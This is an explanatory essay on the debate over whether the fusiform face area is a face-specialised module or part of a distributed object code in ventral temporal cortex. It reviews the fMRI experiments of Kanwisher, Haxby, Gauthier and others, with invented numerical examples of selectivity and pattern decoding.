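# Face-selective areas and distributed codes in the ventral temporal cortex, and what the dispute implies for artificial networks

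## The dispute and the distinctions it turns on

The ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain's temporal lobe, processes what objects look like. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues described a small region of it in humans that responds far more strongly to faces than to other objects. They named it the fusiform face area (FFA) and called it a module, meaning a component specialised for one function. In 2001 James Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues showed volunteers pictures of faces, cats, houses and household objects. The researchers could tell which category a person was viewing from the pattern of activity across a wide stretch of the same cortex, even after excluding the places that responded most to that category. They concluded in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* that the FFA is part of a larger representation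 of all objects.

Specialised regions can coexist with a distributed code, as Haxby and colleagues conceded in a note to their paper. The dispute is mostly about weak responses, such as the FFA's small response when a person looks at a shoe. That response may be part of how the brain represents shoes, or it may be a by-product or a blur in the measurement that no later stage of the brain uses. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have faced a similar question, because those networks contain both features with one clear meaning and information spread over many units.

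### The cortex and the scanner

The FFA takes its name from the fusiform gyrus, a long fold on the underside of the temporal and occipital lobes. *Anatomy and white matter connections of the fusiform gyrus* places the fold between two grooves, the collateral sulcus, which separates it from the parahippocampal gyrus nearer the midline, and the occipitotemporal sulcus, which separates it from the inferior temporal gyrus on the outer side. The FFA sits on the outer side of the fold, about halfway along. The parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, lies closer to the midline.

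Laboratories draw the borders of the ventral temporal cortex differently. Haxby and colleagues took a five-centimetre stretch of four neighbouring folds and kept only the parts where the response differed reliably between categories. That left about 23 cubic centimetres per person, of which about 3 responded most to faces. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (2026) drew the borders using the grooves between folds and maps of where faces, bodies and houses each produced strong responses. In macaques the corresponding region is the inferotemporal cortex, and neuroscientists call its clusters of face-selective neurons face patches.

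Most of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When neurons in part of the brain become more active, the blood there becomes richer in oxygen over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the change. The signal is therefore slow and indirect, and physiologists still do not know exactly how it relates to the firing of the neurons. It is also coarse, because the scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and gives one number for each. A voxel contains a million or so brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*

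Voxel size can affect whether a region appears to be specialised for faces. Several groups had found that the FFA responds strongly to pictures of headless bodies, a problem for the view that it is specialised for faces. Kanwisher and Yovel (2006), in *The Fusiform Face Area*, report that Kanwisher's laboratory repeated the test with voxels of about 4 cubic millimetres instead of the usual 36 and found two adjacent regions, one selective for faces and the other for bodies. The larger voxels had straddled the border and mixed the two signals, an effect known as partial voluming.

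### What "selective" means

Researchers who record from single neurons commonly call a neuron selective if it responds at least twice as strongly to its preferred category as to any other. Huang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in cortical face selectivity predict behavioral performance in face recognition*, trace this rule to single-neuron research and note that the FFA typically meets it when faces are compared with non-face objects.

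The threshold is a convention, and not everyone uses it. For its monkey recordings, *Distinct attentional characteristics of neurons with visual feature coding* (2025) classified a neuron as face-selective if its response to faces was reliably larger than its response to houses and at least 130% of it. The paper expressed this preference as the index (F − H)/(F + H), where F and H are the responses to faces and houses. The index is 0 for a neuron with no preference and 1 for a neuron that responds only to faces. The paper's cut-off corresponds to 0.13, and the two-to-one rule to 0.33. Many fMRI laboratories instead use a statistical test, which a voxel can pass with a small but consistent preference.

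None of these rules requires a neuron or region to respond to nothing else. *Face, eye, and body selective responses in fusiform gyrus and adjacent cortex* (2014) reports 32 face-selective sites, recorded with electrodes inside patients' skulls. Fourteen were in the part of the right hemisphere that contains the FFA, and none of those fourteen still counted as selective when faces were compared with eyes and bodies. Each electrode pools the activity of many cells, much as a voxel does, so the result does not show whether single neurons there are more exclusive.

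### Three positions in 2001

Haxby and colleagues grouped the views of the time into three categories. One view, held by Kanwisher and others, was that the ventral temporal cortex contains a few areas specialised for particular categories, of which two were then known, the FFA and the parahippocampal place area. Kanwisher also held that the cortex around these areas is general-purpose and processes the shape of any object.

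Isabel Gauthier, Michael Tarr and their colleagues agreed that the FFA is specialised, but thought it was specialised for a process rather than for faces. People usually recognise a mug as a mug but a face as a particular person, and they have had a lifetime of practice at telling faces apart. The FFA might do this kind of expert discrimination for whatever a person has learned to tell apart, with faces being the one category in which everybody is an expert. If so, a keen birdwatcher's FFA should respond strongly to birds. Kanwisher and Yovel distinguish this expertise hypothesis from a broader individuation hypothesis, on which any fine discrimination between members of a category would engage the region, even without long practice.

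Haxby's proposal, "object form topography", holds that the ventral temporal cortex contains a map of attributes of visual form, somewhat as the early visual cortex contains maps of position and edge orientation. An object produces a pattern of high and low activity over the whole map, and specialised areas are no longer the basic units. Haxby and colleagues thought the pattern's grain was finer than a centimetre, because they could find it inside the category-selective areas, and coarser than a millimetre, because their scanner could detect it.

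They explained the role of weak responses by analogy with colour vision. Some neurons signal red against green, and others signal yellow against blue. A strongly red light drives the red-green neurons hard and the yellow-blue neurons only slightly, but the slight response determines whether the red looks a bit orange or a bit violet. If the cortex used an alphabet of visual parts, strong responses would identify the parts present and the rest could be ignored. If it instead places each object along continuous dimensions, a low value is as informative about the object as a high one.

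Proponents of distributed codes objected mainly that both kinds of specialised area covered too few objects. People can tell shoes from chairs and bottles from scissors, and an account based on areas for faces and places does not explain how. Defenders of the fusiform face area could fairly reply that they had never tried to explain how people recognise other objects, but this leaves most of object recognition to the general-purpose cortex, about which they had said little.

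The positions have since moved closer together. *Interpreting fMRI data* (2008) proposed that overlapping continuous maps of simple features could produce discrete modules. In *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026) analysed scans of four people who had each viewed 10,000 photographs. They broke FFA activity into component patterns, eight of which recurred in all four people. The most consistent was related to faces, while others were related to animals, food and text. Many of these patterns formed clusters inside a selective area and also extended beyond it. The method only allows components that add to one another, which favours tidy ones that are easy to name, and even voxels 1.8 millimetres wide are too large to show how single neurons behave.

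### Two questions inside the word "distributed"

Leila Reddy and Nancy Kanwisher (2006), in *Coding of Visual Objects in the Ventral Stream*, separated two questions that the word "distributed" tends to merge. The first is whether a few highly selective neurons signal each item (a sparse code) or many broadly tuned neurons signal it jointly (a population code). The second is whether the neurons that carry the information lie together in a cluster or are scattered across the cortex. The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other, so there are four combinations, and each has a plausible example.

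- **Sparse and clustered:** neurons in a macaque face patch, as a signal that a face is present. They respond to faces and to little else, and they sit side by side.
- **Sparse and scattered:** place cells in the rat hippocampus. Each fires when the animal is in a particular spot, few are active at any one spot, and cells for adjacent spots need not be neighbours in the tissue.
- **Population and clustered:** the direction of a moving object in the macaque's middle temporal area. Each neuron responds to a broad range of directions, so only many neurons together fix the direction precisely, but they all lie in one small area.
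- **Population and scattered:** objects as Haxby's group described them, with a shoe represented by a pattern over the whole ventral temporal cortex.

The degree of clustering varies. According to *Distinct response properties between the FFA to faces and the PPA* (2022), the share of neurons that prefer a region's own category has ranged from 29% to 97% across selective regions located with fMRI and then recorded with electrodes in monkeys. Clustering also affects what fMRI can detect. If one neuron in a thousand responded only to scissors, and such neurons were scattered evenly, no voxel would show a preference for scissors. The lack of a "scissors area" in brain scans is therefore poor evidence against a sparse code for scissors.

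Reddy and Kanwisher also pointed out that a code is sparse only relative to what it represents, which resolves part of the disagreement. The same neuron can belong to a sparse code for whether a face is present and to a population code for whose face it is. An invented example uses four cells and pictures of three faces (Anna, Ben and Carla) and a shoe, with each response given as the number of spikes in a short interval.

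| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Shoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Cell 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Cell 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The response of either cell 1 or cell 2 alone is enough to tell whether a face is present. Cell 1, for example, fires at least six times for every face and never for the shoe. In a real cortex, such cells would be a small, highly selective minority among many thousands of cells like 3 and 4, which makes the code sparse.

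Cell 1 is less able to distinguish one face from another. It fires 10 times for Anna and 8 for Carla, a ratio of 1.25, so it is not selective for Anna under the two-to-one rule. Cells 1 and 2 together do identify her, because their difference (cell 1 minus cell 2) is +4 for Anna, −4 for Ben and 0 for Carla. Their sum gives only the category, since it is 16 for every face and 0 for the shoe. A researcher testing category could therefore record from cell 1 and report a sparse code, while another testing identity could report a population code, and both would be right about the variable they tested.

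Population codes can represent more items with the same number of cells. If each of N on-off cells stands for one item, they can signal N items, but if combinations count, there are 2^N patterns, so four cells give sixteen instead of four. But population codes become ambiguous when two items appear together. Suppose Anna and Ben stand side by side, and each cell's response is the average of its responses to the two of them alone. Cells 1 and 2 then both fire 8 times, as they do for Carla alone.

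The table also shows the effect of pooling. If a voxel's signal followed the total number of spikes, a voxel with just these four cells would register 22, 23 and 24 for the faces and 14 for the shoe. The ratio is about 1.6, which fails the two-to-one rule even though half the cells never respond to the shoe. The face totals differ only because of cell 3, the one cell that prefers shoes, since cells 1 and 2 add up to 16 for each face.

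### Selectivity, information and use

Cell 3 shows the difference between three claims that people on both sides have often confused: that a region responds selectively, that it contains information, and that the brain uses that information. The cell is selective for shoes, firing nine spikes for them and at most three for any face. It still contains information about faces. If it gave the same counts every time, an experimenter recording only from this cell could name the face on the screen. Whether the brain uses that information depends on readout, the connections through which later stages receive input from these cells. If the neurons that recognise Anna receive input only from cells 1 and 2, silencing cell 3 will not affect recognition of her.

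A region can also carry information about categories without being selective for any of them. Suppose two voxels respond at levels 3 and 1 to shoes and at levels 1 and 3 to chairs. The region's average response is 2 for both, so it has no overall preference, but the pattern of responses distinguishes shoes from chairs perfectly. The retina is an extreme case, since it carries all the visual information that distinguishes a face from a shoe but is not a face area.

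Claims about selectivity, information and use need different kinds of evidence. Comparing average responses can establish selectivity. Decoding, which means inferring the stimulus from a pattern of activity, can establish information. Use is harder to show, and the best evidence comes from interfering with the region and seeing which abilities suffer. Haxby and colleagues measured information, but decoding alone could not support their further claim that small responses are "an integral part of these representations". Kanwisher and Yovel challenged this claim, writing that even if the FFA did contain information about shoes, it would not be clear that perception relies on it. They pointed to people who have lost the ability to recognise faces after brain damage but apparently still recognise objects normally.

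The same demand applies to selectivity, since an area's strong preference for faces does not prove that the brain uses that preference to recognise them. Huang and colleagues measured how strongly the FFA preferred faces to objects in nearly 300 students, and tested the students' memory for faces outside the scanner, controlling for their memory for flowers. Students with a stronger preference remembered faces slightly better. The correlation was 0.16, which accounts for between 2 and 3% of the differences between people, and the association held up in a separate group of about 200. This fits the idea that the brain uses the FFA's preference for faces, but it does not show that selectivity improves memory, because paying closer attention to faces might increase both.

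## Average responses: how the fusiform face area was identified

To locate the FFA, researchers show a person many faces and many objects, average each voxel's signal over each set, and look for a cluster of voxels where the average for faces is reliably higher. Kanwisher's group turned to this comparison after searching for several months, with little success, for regions that process visual shape. They chose faces because scanner time was expensive and there was already evidence from behaviour, animal recordings and patients with brain damage that the back of the right hemisphere contained special machinery for faces.

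Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned 15 people as they looked at faces and assorted common objects. In 12 of them, part of the fusiform gyrus was significantly more active for faces than for objects. About half the subjects had this response only on the right side and the others had it on both sides, according to *Gender differences in hemispheric asymmetry for face processing*. The three people without a clear face area may have lacked one, or the scan may have missed it because of head movement or a weak signal.

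### Fixing the region before testing it

The researchers then marked the region separately in each person and kept its borders fixed for every later test. This procedure, now called a functional localiser, became standard in the field. Brains vary in shape, so a point inside the face area in one person may lie outside it in another, and averaging several brains blurs the region.

Fixed borders also reduce the risk of false positives. A scan contains tens of thousands of voxels. If a researcher tests 20,000 of them and accepts a one-in-twenty risk of a false positive each time, about 1,000 will appear to respond more strongly to faces by chance. A researcher who has already chosen the region makes only one comparison, on new data.

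A stronger response to faces than to assorted objects is hard to interpret because the pictures differ in many ways. Faces have a characteristic mix of light and dark, all belong to one category, are parts of living people, and attract attention. Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun therefore ran four further tests, each on five people.

- **Scrambled faces.** The region responded more to two-tone pictures of faces than to the same kind of picture with its parts rearranged. Scrambling keeps the amounts of black and white but destroys the face, so a response to simple visual features should have survived it.
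- **Houses.** Photographs of faces from the front produced a stronger response than photographs of houses from the front. Houses, like faces, form a single category whose members share a standard layout, which the assorted objects did not.
- **Hands.** A different group of five saw faces in three-quarter view, with the hair concealed, and human hands. A region for anything human or alive should have responded to both.
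- **Hands with a task.** The same kinds of picture appeared again, but now people had to judge whether consecutive pictures matched. This made them attend to the hands and tell one hand from another, and the region still preferred faces.

The paper concluded that the results ruled out three other explanations: visual attention, the processing of any human or animate form, and "subordinate-level classification" (telling apart members of one category). The evidence against the last explanation was the weakest, because it came mainly from the matching task, and few people have had much practice at telling hands apart.

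In early experiments by Kanwisher's laboratory, front-view faces raised the signal in the fusiform face area by about 1.9 to 2.3%, compared with 0.7% for hands and 0.6% for buildings. The response to faces was therefore about 2.7 to 3.8 times the response to the other categories.

### Weak responses and the choice of comparison

Kanwisher, Stanley and Harris (1999) revisited whether the region responds to living things in general. For each category, they measured how far the signal rose above its level while a person looked at a plain fixation point. The last column below gives the response to human faces divided by the response to each category.

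| Category | Signal change | Faces ÷ category |
|---|---|---|
| Human faces | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| Human heads | 1.7% | 1.2 |
| Animal heads | 1.3% | 1.5 |
| Whole animals | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| Human bodies without heads | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| Animal bodies without heads | 0.8% | 2.5 |
| Inanimate objects | 0.7% | 2.9 |

Removing the head from an image of an animal reduces the response almost to the level for objects, which suggests that faces rather than animals drive the region. But the response declines gradually across stimuli, and an inanimate object still produces about a third of the response to a face. Kanwisher treated this weaker response as unimportant, while Haxby later treated it as part of the code.

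Tong and colleagues (2000) found that the region responds equally strongly to human, cat and cartoon faces. Covering the eyes made no difference, but eyes shown alone produced a weaker response, so the region is not simply an eye detector. The researchers concluded that it is tuned to "the broad category of faces".

The ratios in the table depend on the baseline, so the claim that the FFA responds three times as strongly to faces as to objects depends partly on it too. Suppose any picture, even a meaningless texture, raised the signal by 0.3%, and a researcher subtracted this amount as general visual activity. The responses would then be 1.7% for faces and 0.4% for objects, and the ratio would rise from 2.9 to more than 4 without any change in the brain.

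The choice of comparison can also change how large the face area looks. McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, inserted faces into a continuously changing montage of other pictures. The faces activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides of the brain when the other pictures were meaningless non-objects, but only a small region on the right when they were common objects.

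A background montage of objects continuously activates cortex that responds to any object, so adding a face increases the response little there. An increase appears only in cortex that responds more to faces than to objects. When the background shows non-objects instead, a face increases the response wherever cortex responds to faces, even if that cortex responds just as strongly to a chair.

As a check, the researchers repeated the experiment with flowers. Flowers among non-objects also activated the fusiform gyrus on both sides, while flowers among objects activated nothing. McCarthy and colleagues concluded that faces and flowers activate large, partly overlapping regions, and that a smaller region, mainly on the right, responds specifically to faces. Both sides of the later dispute could have cited this experiment. Researchers interested in specialisation would use objects as the background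 and find a small face area, while those interested in everything a face activates would use non-objects and find a much larger region.

### Faces or expertise

People have had more practice with faces than with hands or houses, and the expertise hypothesis rests on that difference. Tarr and Gauthier (2000), in *FFA*, accepted that the region is involved in face processing but proposed that the initials stand for "flexible fusiform area". They added that expertise makes fine discrimination automatic. For example, an experienced birdwatcher recognizes a robin involuntarily, while a beginner needs some effort to identify it.

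To separate the effect of faces from that of practice, Gauthier, Tarr and colleagues (1999) used greebles, computer-generated figures that share the same arrangement of protruding parts but differ in the parts' shapes. Nobody has seen a greeble before an experiment, so the researchers control all the practice. They trained volunteers to recognise individual greebles, then scanned their brains as they matched upright greebles and inverted ones. Inversion makes faces much harder to recognise than it does most other objects, so a difference between upright and inverted greebles would suggest that people were processing them like faces. As people became experts, the face areas of the right hemisphere responded increasingly to upright greebles compared with inverted ones. The same areas also responded more in experts than in novices when people simply looked at greebles.

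Gauthier and her colleagues (2000) then scanned people with years of expertise in either birds or cars. In some runs they judged the identity of the pictures, and in others only their location. Accuracy was similar on the two tasks, at 89% and 86%. The face area responded more to birds in bird experts and more to cars in car experts. The group concluded that expertise and the level at which people categorise things, rather than the superficial properties of objects, determine what the region specialises in.

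Each of these experiments makes up for a weakness of the other. Existing experts might differ from other people in ways unrelated to practice, whereas the greeble study trained its own experts. But a few hours with greebles is a poor substitute for years of birdwatching. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists further supporting studies of chess players and of people who know the "Digimon" cartoon characters, and describes the debate as ongoing.

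Sceptics replied that the objects resembled faces. Birds have heads and eyes, and people readily see a face in the front of a car. Resemblance cannot fully explain the results for birds and cars, because the fusiform face area responded less in novices who saw the same pictures. But experts may look longer at the informative parts of a picture, or pay closer attention to pictures they care about, and attention raises responses in many visual areas.

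The objection is stronger for the greeble experiments. Brants, Wagemans and Op de Beeck (2011) repeated the training experiment with eight people over ten one-hour sessions, and scanned them before as well as after. The face area already responded more to upright greebles than to inverted ones before training, and training did not increase the difference. Volunteers said afterwards that they had seen the figures as face-like. The group was small, and failing to find an increase is weaker evidence than finding one, but the result undermines the assumption that greebles are a neutral test. Chess positions do not look like faces, so resemblance cannot explain the results from chess players, although attention still might.

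Grill-Spector, Knouf and Kanwisher (2004), in *The fusiform face area subserves face perception, not generic within-category identification*, tested the expertise account by comparing trials on which people succeeded and failed, rather than comparing categories. They flashed pictures so briefly that viewers sometimes identified the object, sometimes only detected what kind of thing it was, and sometimes missed it. Activity in the face area was higher when people detected a face, and also correlated with whether they identified whose face it was. For most other objects, including cars seen by car experts, successful identification correlated with activity elsewhere in the ventral temporal cortex.

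These results are better evidence than another comparison of averages because they tie the signal to what the person managed to perceive. They also count directly against the claim that the region identifies whatever a person is an expert on. A defender of that claim could answer that car experts may need longer than a brief flash to use their skill, in which case the experiment did not test them performing as experts. The results are also correlational, so they do not show that activity in the region caused people to recognise the faces.

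Yovel and Kanwisher (2004) tested a related idea, that the region analyses the spacing of parts in any object. They showed people pairs of faces and pairs of houses that differed either in their parts or in the distances between them, and asked them to spot the difference. The face area was equally active in both face tasks and only weakly active in both house tasks. So having people process houses in a supposedly face-like way, by comparing the spacing of their parts, was not enough to activate it strongly.

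Together, these experiments make it likely that expertise can raise the FFA's response to some non-face objects. They give much less support to the claim that faces engage the region only because everybody is an expert on them, since faces still produced the largest response in the bird and car experts. Tarr and Gauthier's account can explain this, because even a devoted birdwatcher has had more practice with faces than with birds, but that flexibility also makes the account hard to refute.

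People often confuse a region's function with its origin. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* describes genes as more likely to supply the specialisation on the face-specific view, and experience as playing the vital role on the expertise view. But a region could respond only to faces in adulthood and still have become that way because infants see so many of them.

### Finer voxels and more pictures

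An average over a whole region can hide differences within it. Scans with smaller voxels had already separated the FFA from a neighbouring area for bodies, and raised the possibility that the FFA itself contained patches with different preferences. Grill-Spector, Sayres and Ress (2006) used voxels about a millimetre across and reported small clusters inside it that strongly preferred other things, including cars and animals. If so, the region would prefer faces on average because its face-preferring voxels outnumbered the others.

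Critics objected to how the study had selected and measured those voxels. For example, suppose 400 voxels respond equally to faces, cars, animals and sculptures, and a noisy scanner measures each one once. By chance, about 100 will appear to respond most to cars. If the researcher groups those 100 and plots the same measurements, the group will show a clear preference for cars, but a second scan would show none. Using separate data to choose and test voxels, as the 1997 study did, prevents this mistake.

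According to *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, the group later withdrew part of its claim. Kanwisher's laboratory also examined the face area at high resolution and found no voxels in or near it that were selective for other categories.

The idea of a patchwork has survived in other forms. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition* cites work by Weiner and Grill-Spector that found several centres in the region, responsive to different types of stimulus. It also cites a study by McGugin and colleagues that again linked the region's activity to expertise, using a more powerful scanner and voxels of one cubic millimetre. This matters for the dispute because blurring from neighbouring tissue is a standard explanation for responses to cars in the face area. Smaller voxels reduce that blurring but do not remove it, since even a cubic millimetre holds tens of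 thousands of neurons.

All of these studies used a limited set of pictures, so an untested picture of something else might drive the region as strongly as a face does. To address this, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) recorded responses to a modest set of photographs and trained artificial neural networks to predict the response to a new picture. They used the predictions to search a vast collection of pictures, and also generated new pictures with high predicted responses. The pictures with the highest predicted responses for the face area were all unmistakably faces.

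This is a much harder test than comparing faces with houses and hands, because the search could have turned up a counterexample that no experimenter would have thought of. However, the rankings depend on predictions, and a model trained on ordinary photographs could be wrong about very unusual ones. The result is compatible with the components for animals, food and text that van Dyck and colleagues found in the same region, because the search identified what activates the region most strongly, while the component analysis described how its response varies over everything else a person sees.

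### What an average response leaves open

Average responses are good evidence about which stimuli activate a region, and they can count against a proposed function. For example, whole animals produce only half the response in the FFA that human faces do, which counts against the idea that it handles all living things. This argument assumes that a region responds more strongly when it contributes more. That is reasonable but not certain, because difficulty and attention also change the signal, and practice might let a region do the same work with less activity.

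Equal averages are even less informative. Tong and colleagues found that cat and human faces produce the same average response in the FFA, but the region could still distinguish them, just as two different words can have the same number of letters. Yovel and Kanwisher (2005) got around this limitation with adaptation, a method that relies on the signal falling when a stimulus repeats. If a region distinguishes two pictures, showing one after the other should produce a larger signal than showing the same picture twice. In the FFA, two different upright faces produced a larger signal than a repeated face, but there was no such increase for chairs or upside-down faces. The FFA therefore registers differences between faces that its average response to each face would not reveal, although the method may miss differences that the neurons signal without adapting.

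The 0.7% response to objects is the hardest to interpret. All the neurons in the region might fire weakly for a shoe, or a few might fire strongly while the rest stay silent. The signal might also come partly from neighbouring cortex, or from a general increase in activity whenever a person looks at something. The average would be the same in each case, even if the pattern across voxels differed between a shoe and a bottle.

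## Response patterns: Haxby's evidence for a distributed code

Two years before the main experiment, Haxby's laboratory had found signs that the weaker responses might matter. In *Distributed representation of objects in the human ventral visual pathway*, Ishai, Ungerleider and colleagues (1999) reported separate regions of the ventral temporal cortex that responded most to faces, to houses and to chairs. The chair region was hard to reconcile with the idea of a few special-purpose areas, because people have no obvious need for one devoted to chairs. Each region also responded significantly to the other two categories. The group concluded that the cortex represents an object over a wide area, not only where the response peaks.

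These were still average responses. The 2001 experiment tested whether the patterns across voxels differed.

### The experiment

Haxby and colleagues scanned five women and one man as they looked at greyscale pictures from eight categories: faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures. The scrambling kept the mix of coarse and fine detail in the original photographs but destroyed the shapes.

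Each person completed twelve runs, each with one 24-second block per category and 12 seconds of rest between blocks. A new picture appeared every two seconds during a block, and the volunteers had to spot repeats, which showed the same face or object from a different angle. In total, each person spent a little under five minutes looking at each category.

The researchers kept only "object-selective" voxels, whose responses differed among the seven meaningful categories at a significance threshold of one in a million. A voxel could qualify by preferring any category. They used all twelve runs to choose the voxels, so the selection was not fully independent of the later test, but with such a strict threshold hardly any voxel could have qualified through noise alone. They also skipped smoothing, a common step that averages each voxel with its neighbours and would have blurred the patterns.

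They then split each person's data into odd-numbered and even-numbered runs, six of each. If the brain responds to shoes with a characteristic pattern, the pattern for shoes in the odd runs should resemble the pattern for shoes in the even runs more than it resembles the pattern for chairs.

### How a comparison works

Some voxels respond strongly to every picture, which would make all the patterns look alike. The researchers therefore subtracted each voxel's average response across all categories from its response to each category, separately for each half of the data. The result is positive if the voxel responded more to that category than its average and negative if it responded less.

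The invented example below has five voxels and three categories. The first four rows show the subtraction for the odd runs, and the last four show the patterns the method compares.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Voxel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, odd runs | 7 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Shoes, odd runs | 6 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Chairs, odd runs | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Voxel's average, odd runs | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
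| **Shoes minus average, odd** | +1 | −2 | −2 | +4 | −1 |
| **Chairs minus average, odd** | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +4 |
| **Shoes minus average, even** | +1 | −1 | −3 | +4 | −1 |
| **Chairs minus average, even** | −3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

The next step is to correlate the patterns from the two halves. A correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how consistently two patterns are high and low in the same voxels. It ignores their overall level, which is what an average response measures.

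In the example, the patterns from the odd and even runs correlate at 0.96 for both shoes and chairs. Between categories, the correlation is −0.19 for shoes in the odd runs and chairs in the even runs, and −0.15 for chairs in the odd runs and shoes in the even runs.

Each within-category correlation is then compared with each between-category correlation, which gives four comparisons for every pair of categories. A comparison is correct if the within-category correlation is higher. All four are correct here, so the accuracy for this pair is 100%, where chance is 50%. Because any margin counts, high accuracy shows that the patterns were repeatable but not how different they were.

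Voxel 4 responds most to shoes and voxel 5 to chairs, so the correct comparisons might depend entirely on those two. Removing them leaves three voxels that all respond most to faces. The within-category correlations fall to 0.87 for shoes and 0.79 for chairs, but the between-category correlations are now −0.94 and −0.65, and all four comparisons are still correct. Much of the difference comes from voxel 1, which responds most to faces but three times as strongly to shoes as to chairs in the odd runs. Haxby and colleagues ran the same test on their real data.

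### The results

The table shows what percentage of the comparisons involving each category were correct, averaged over the six people. For the middle column, the researchers removed every voxel that, in either half of the data, responded most to one of the two categories being compared. The last column uses only the voxels that responded most to faces.

| Category | All object-selective voxels | Without voxels preferring either category | Face-preferring voxels only |
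|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Houses | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Cats | 98 | 95 | 76 |
| Bottles | 90 | 89 | 81 |
| Scissors | 92 | 85 | 77 |
| Shoes | 92 | 90 | 70 |
| Chairs | 96 | 98 | 77 |
| Scrambled pictures | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| **Overall** | **96** | **94** | **83** |

The overall accuracy of 96% comes from choosing between two categories at a time. The researchers also applied a harder test, in which the within-category correlation had to beat the correlations with all seven other categories at once. It did so in 83% of cases, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Accuracy was still 100% for faces, houses and scrambled pictures, but fell to 67% for bottles and scissors. The method also distinguished the four kinds of small man-made object from one another, with accuracies between 83% and 97%.

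Excluding the voxels that preferred either category removed about a third of the cortex on average, but accuracy fell only to 94%. This is strong evidence that the information extends beyond the most responsive voxels. In case signal from the excluded voxels had blurred into their neighbors, the researchers also removed every adjacent voxel. This discarded 58% of the voxels on average, and accuracy was still 92%.

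The result inside the face-preferring region matters most for the dispute but is the least secure. Accuracy there was 83% overall and better than chance for every category except shoes. The 70% for shoes had a standard error of 16 percentage points, so it is compatible with anything from guessing to near-perfect performance. The published standard errors also imply a one-sided test, which checks only for accuracy above chance. That choice is reasonable, but cats and bottles would have missed the threshold on a two-sided test. Critics later objected that the 83% pools comparisons involving faces with comparisons between other categories.

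The face-preferring region, where accuracy dropped from 96% to 83%, contained at most about 70 voxels. The cat-preferring region was slightly smaller and reached 85%. The regions preferring houses and small objects were two to three times as large as the face-preferring one, and reached 93% and 94%. Accuracy may therefore depend more on the number of voxels than on which category they prefer, so the drop may not show that the face-preferring region is partly specialised.

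Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004) later applied a more flexible method to the same scans in *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*. They trained an artificial neural network to classify the patterns, and it correctly classified about 83% of those not used in training. Pietrini, Schouten and colleagues have released the scans as a public dataset, *Visual object recognition*.

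### Photographs and line drawings

Pictures of houses differ from pictures of shoes in brightness, contrast and the amount of fine detail, and those differences alone could produce different response patterns. This concern is serious because the 2001 analysis worked nearly as well in two other parts of visual cortex, with 94% accuracy on the side of the temporal lobe and 92% in the occipital lobe.

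To address it, the researchers reanalyzed scans that Ishai and colleagues had collected, in which people saw photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs. They tested whether the response to a line drawing of a chair was more like the response to a photograph of a chair than the response to a photograph of a house, and did the same in the other direction. Accuracy was 96%, even without the voxels that responded most to either category.

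A line drawing has very different brightness and contrast from a photograph, so those properties cannot explain the match. But a drawing of a house keeps the house's outline and layout, so the patterns could still reflect general shape, which would suit Haxby's idea of a map of visual form. The test also used only three categories, two of which (faces and houses) were among the easiest in the main experiment. It did not show that the patterns for shoes and bottles also match between photographs and line drawings.

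### From patterns to a code

Haxby and colleagues could identify the category of a viewed object from voxels that responded most strongly to other categories, so they argued that strong and weak responses together make up the representation, as they do in colour vision. They thought the brain might represent each face by how it differs from an average face along a few dimensions.

For example, one group of neurons might respond strongly to faces with wider-than-average noses and weekly to faces with narrower ones. A weak response would then mean a narrow nose, not a missing one. The researchers cited behavioural experiments that supported this kind of opponent code for faces.

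Such a code also has a large capacity. Ten dimensions with three levels each (low, medium and high) can represent 3^10 = 59,049 faces. If later stages of the brain ignored the difference between low and medium responses, they could distinguish only 2^10 = 1,024.

The experiment does not fully support this argument, because it removed voxels by the category they preferred, not by how strongly they responded. In the invented example, voxel 1 responds to faces at 7 and to shoes at 6, so its response to shoes is "non-maximal" in Haxby's sense but not weak. Some of the information in the real data may have come from voxels like this one, which respond well to several categories, rather than from the faint responses that the colour comparison is about.

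In their theory of object form topography, Haxby's group also suggested that neighbouring places in the cortex represent forms that are related visually, structurally or in meaning. In monkey temporal cortex, neurons that respond to similar features are grouped in columns less than a millimetre wide. The group reasoned that if columns responding to different features were mixed at random, a scanner with voxels of about 3.5 millimetres should not detect a pattern. Since the scanner did detect one, they inferred that the columns were arranged in some larger-scale order.

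But a random mixture would not cancel out completely. If a voxel contained 40 columns, each equally likely to prefer shoes or chairs, a split of 24 to 16 would not be unusual. The imbalance would stay in the same place in every run, so it would appear in both the odd and even halves of the data. Repeatable patterns are therefore weaker evidence for an orderly map than they first appear.

In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a computer model of object processing on six categories of photographs from an earlier brain-scanning study, then analysed the activity in its object-encoding layer as if it were fMRI data. The same model produced results consistent with both Haxby's experiment and a later one from Kanwisher's laboratory that had seemed to contradict it. If a single system can produce both sets of results, neither set is enough to identify how the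 system is organised.

### What Haxby's group conceded

In the main text of the paper, Haxby and colleagues suggested that the FFA is not dedicated to faces. They were more cautious in the notes, where they wrote that theories of specialised regions were "not inconsistent with a coexisting functional architecture" that represents all categories. They objected that those theories did not explain how the rest of the architecture was organised.

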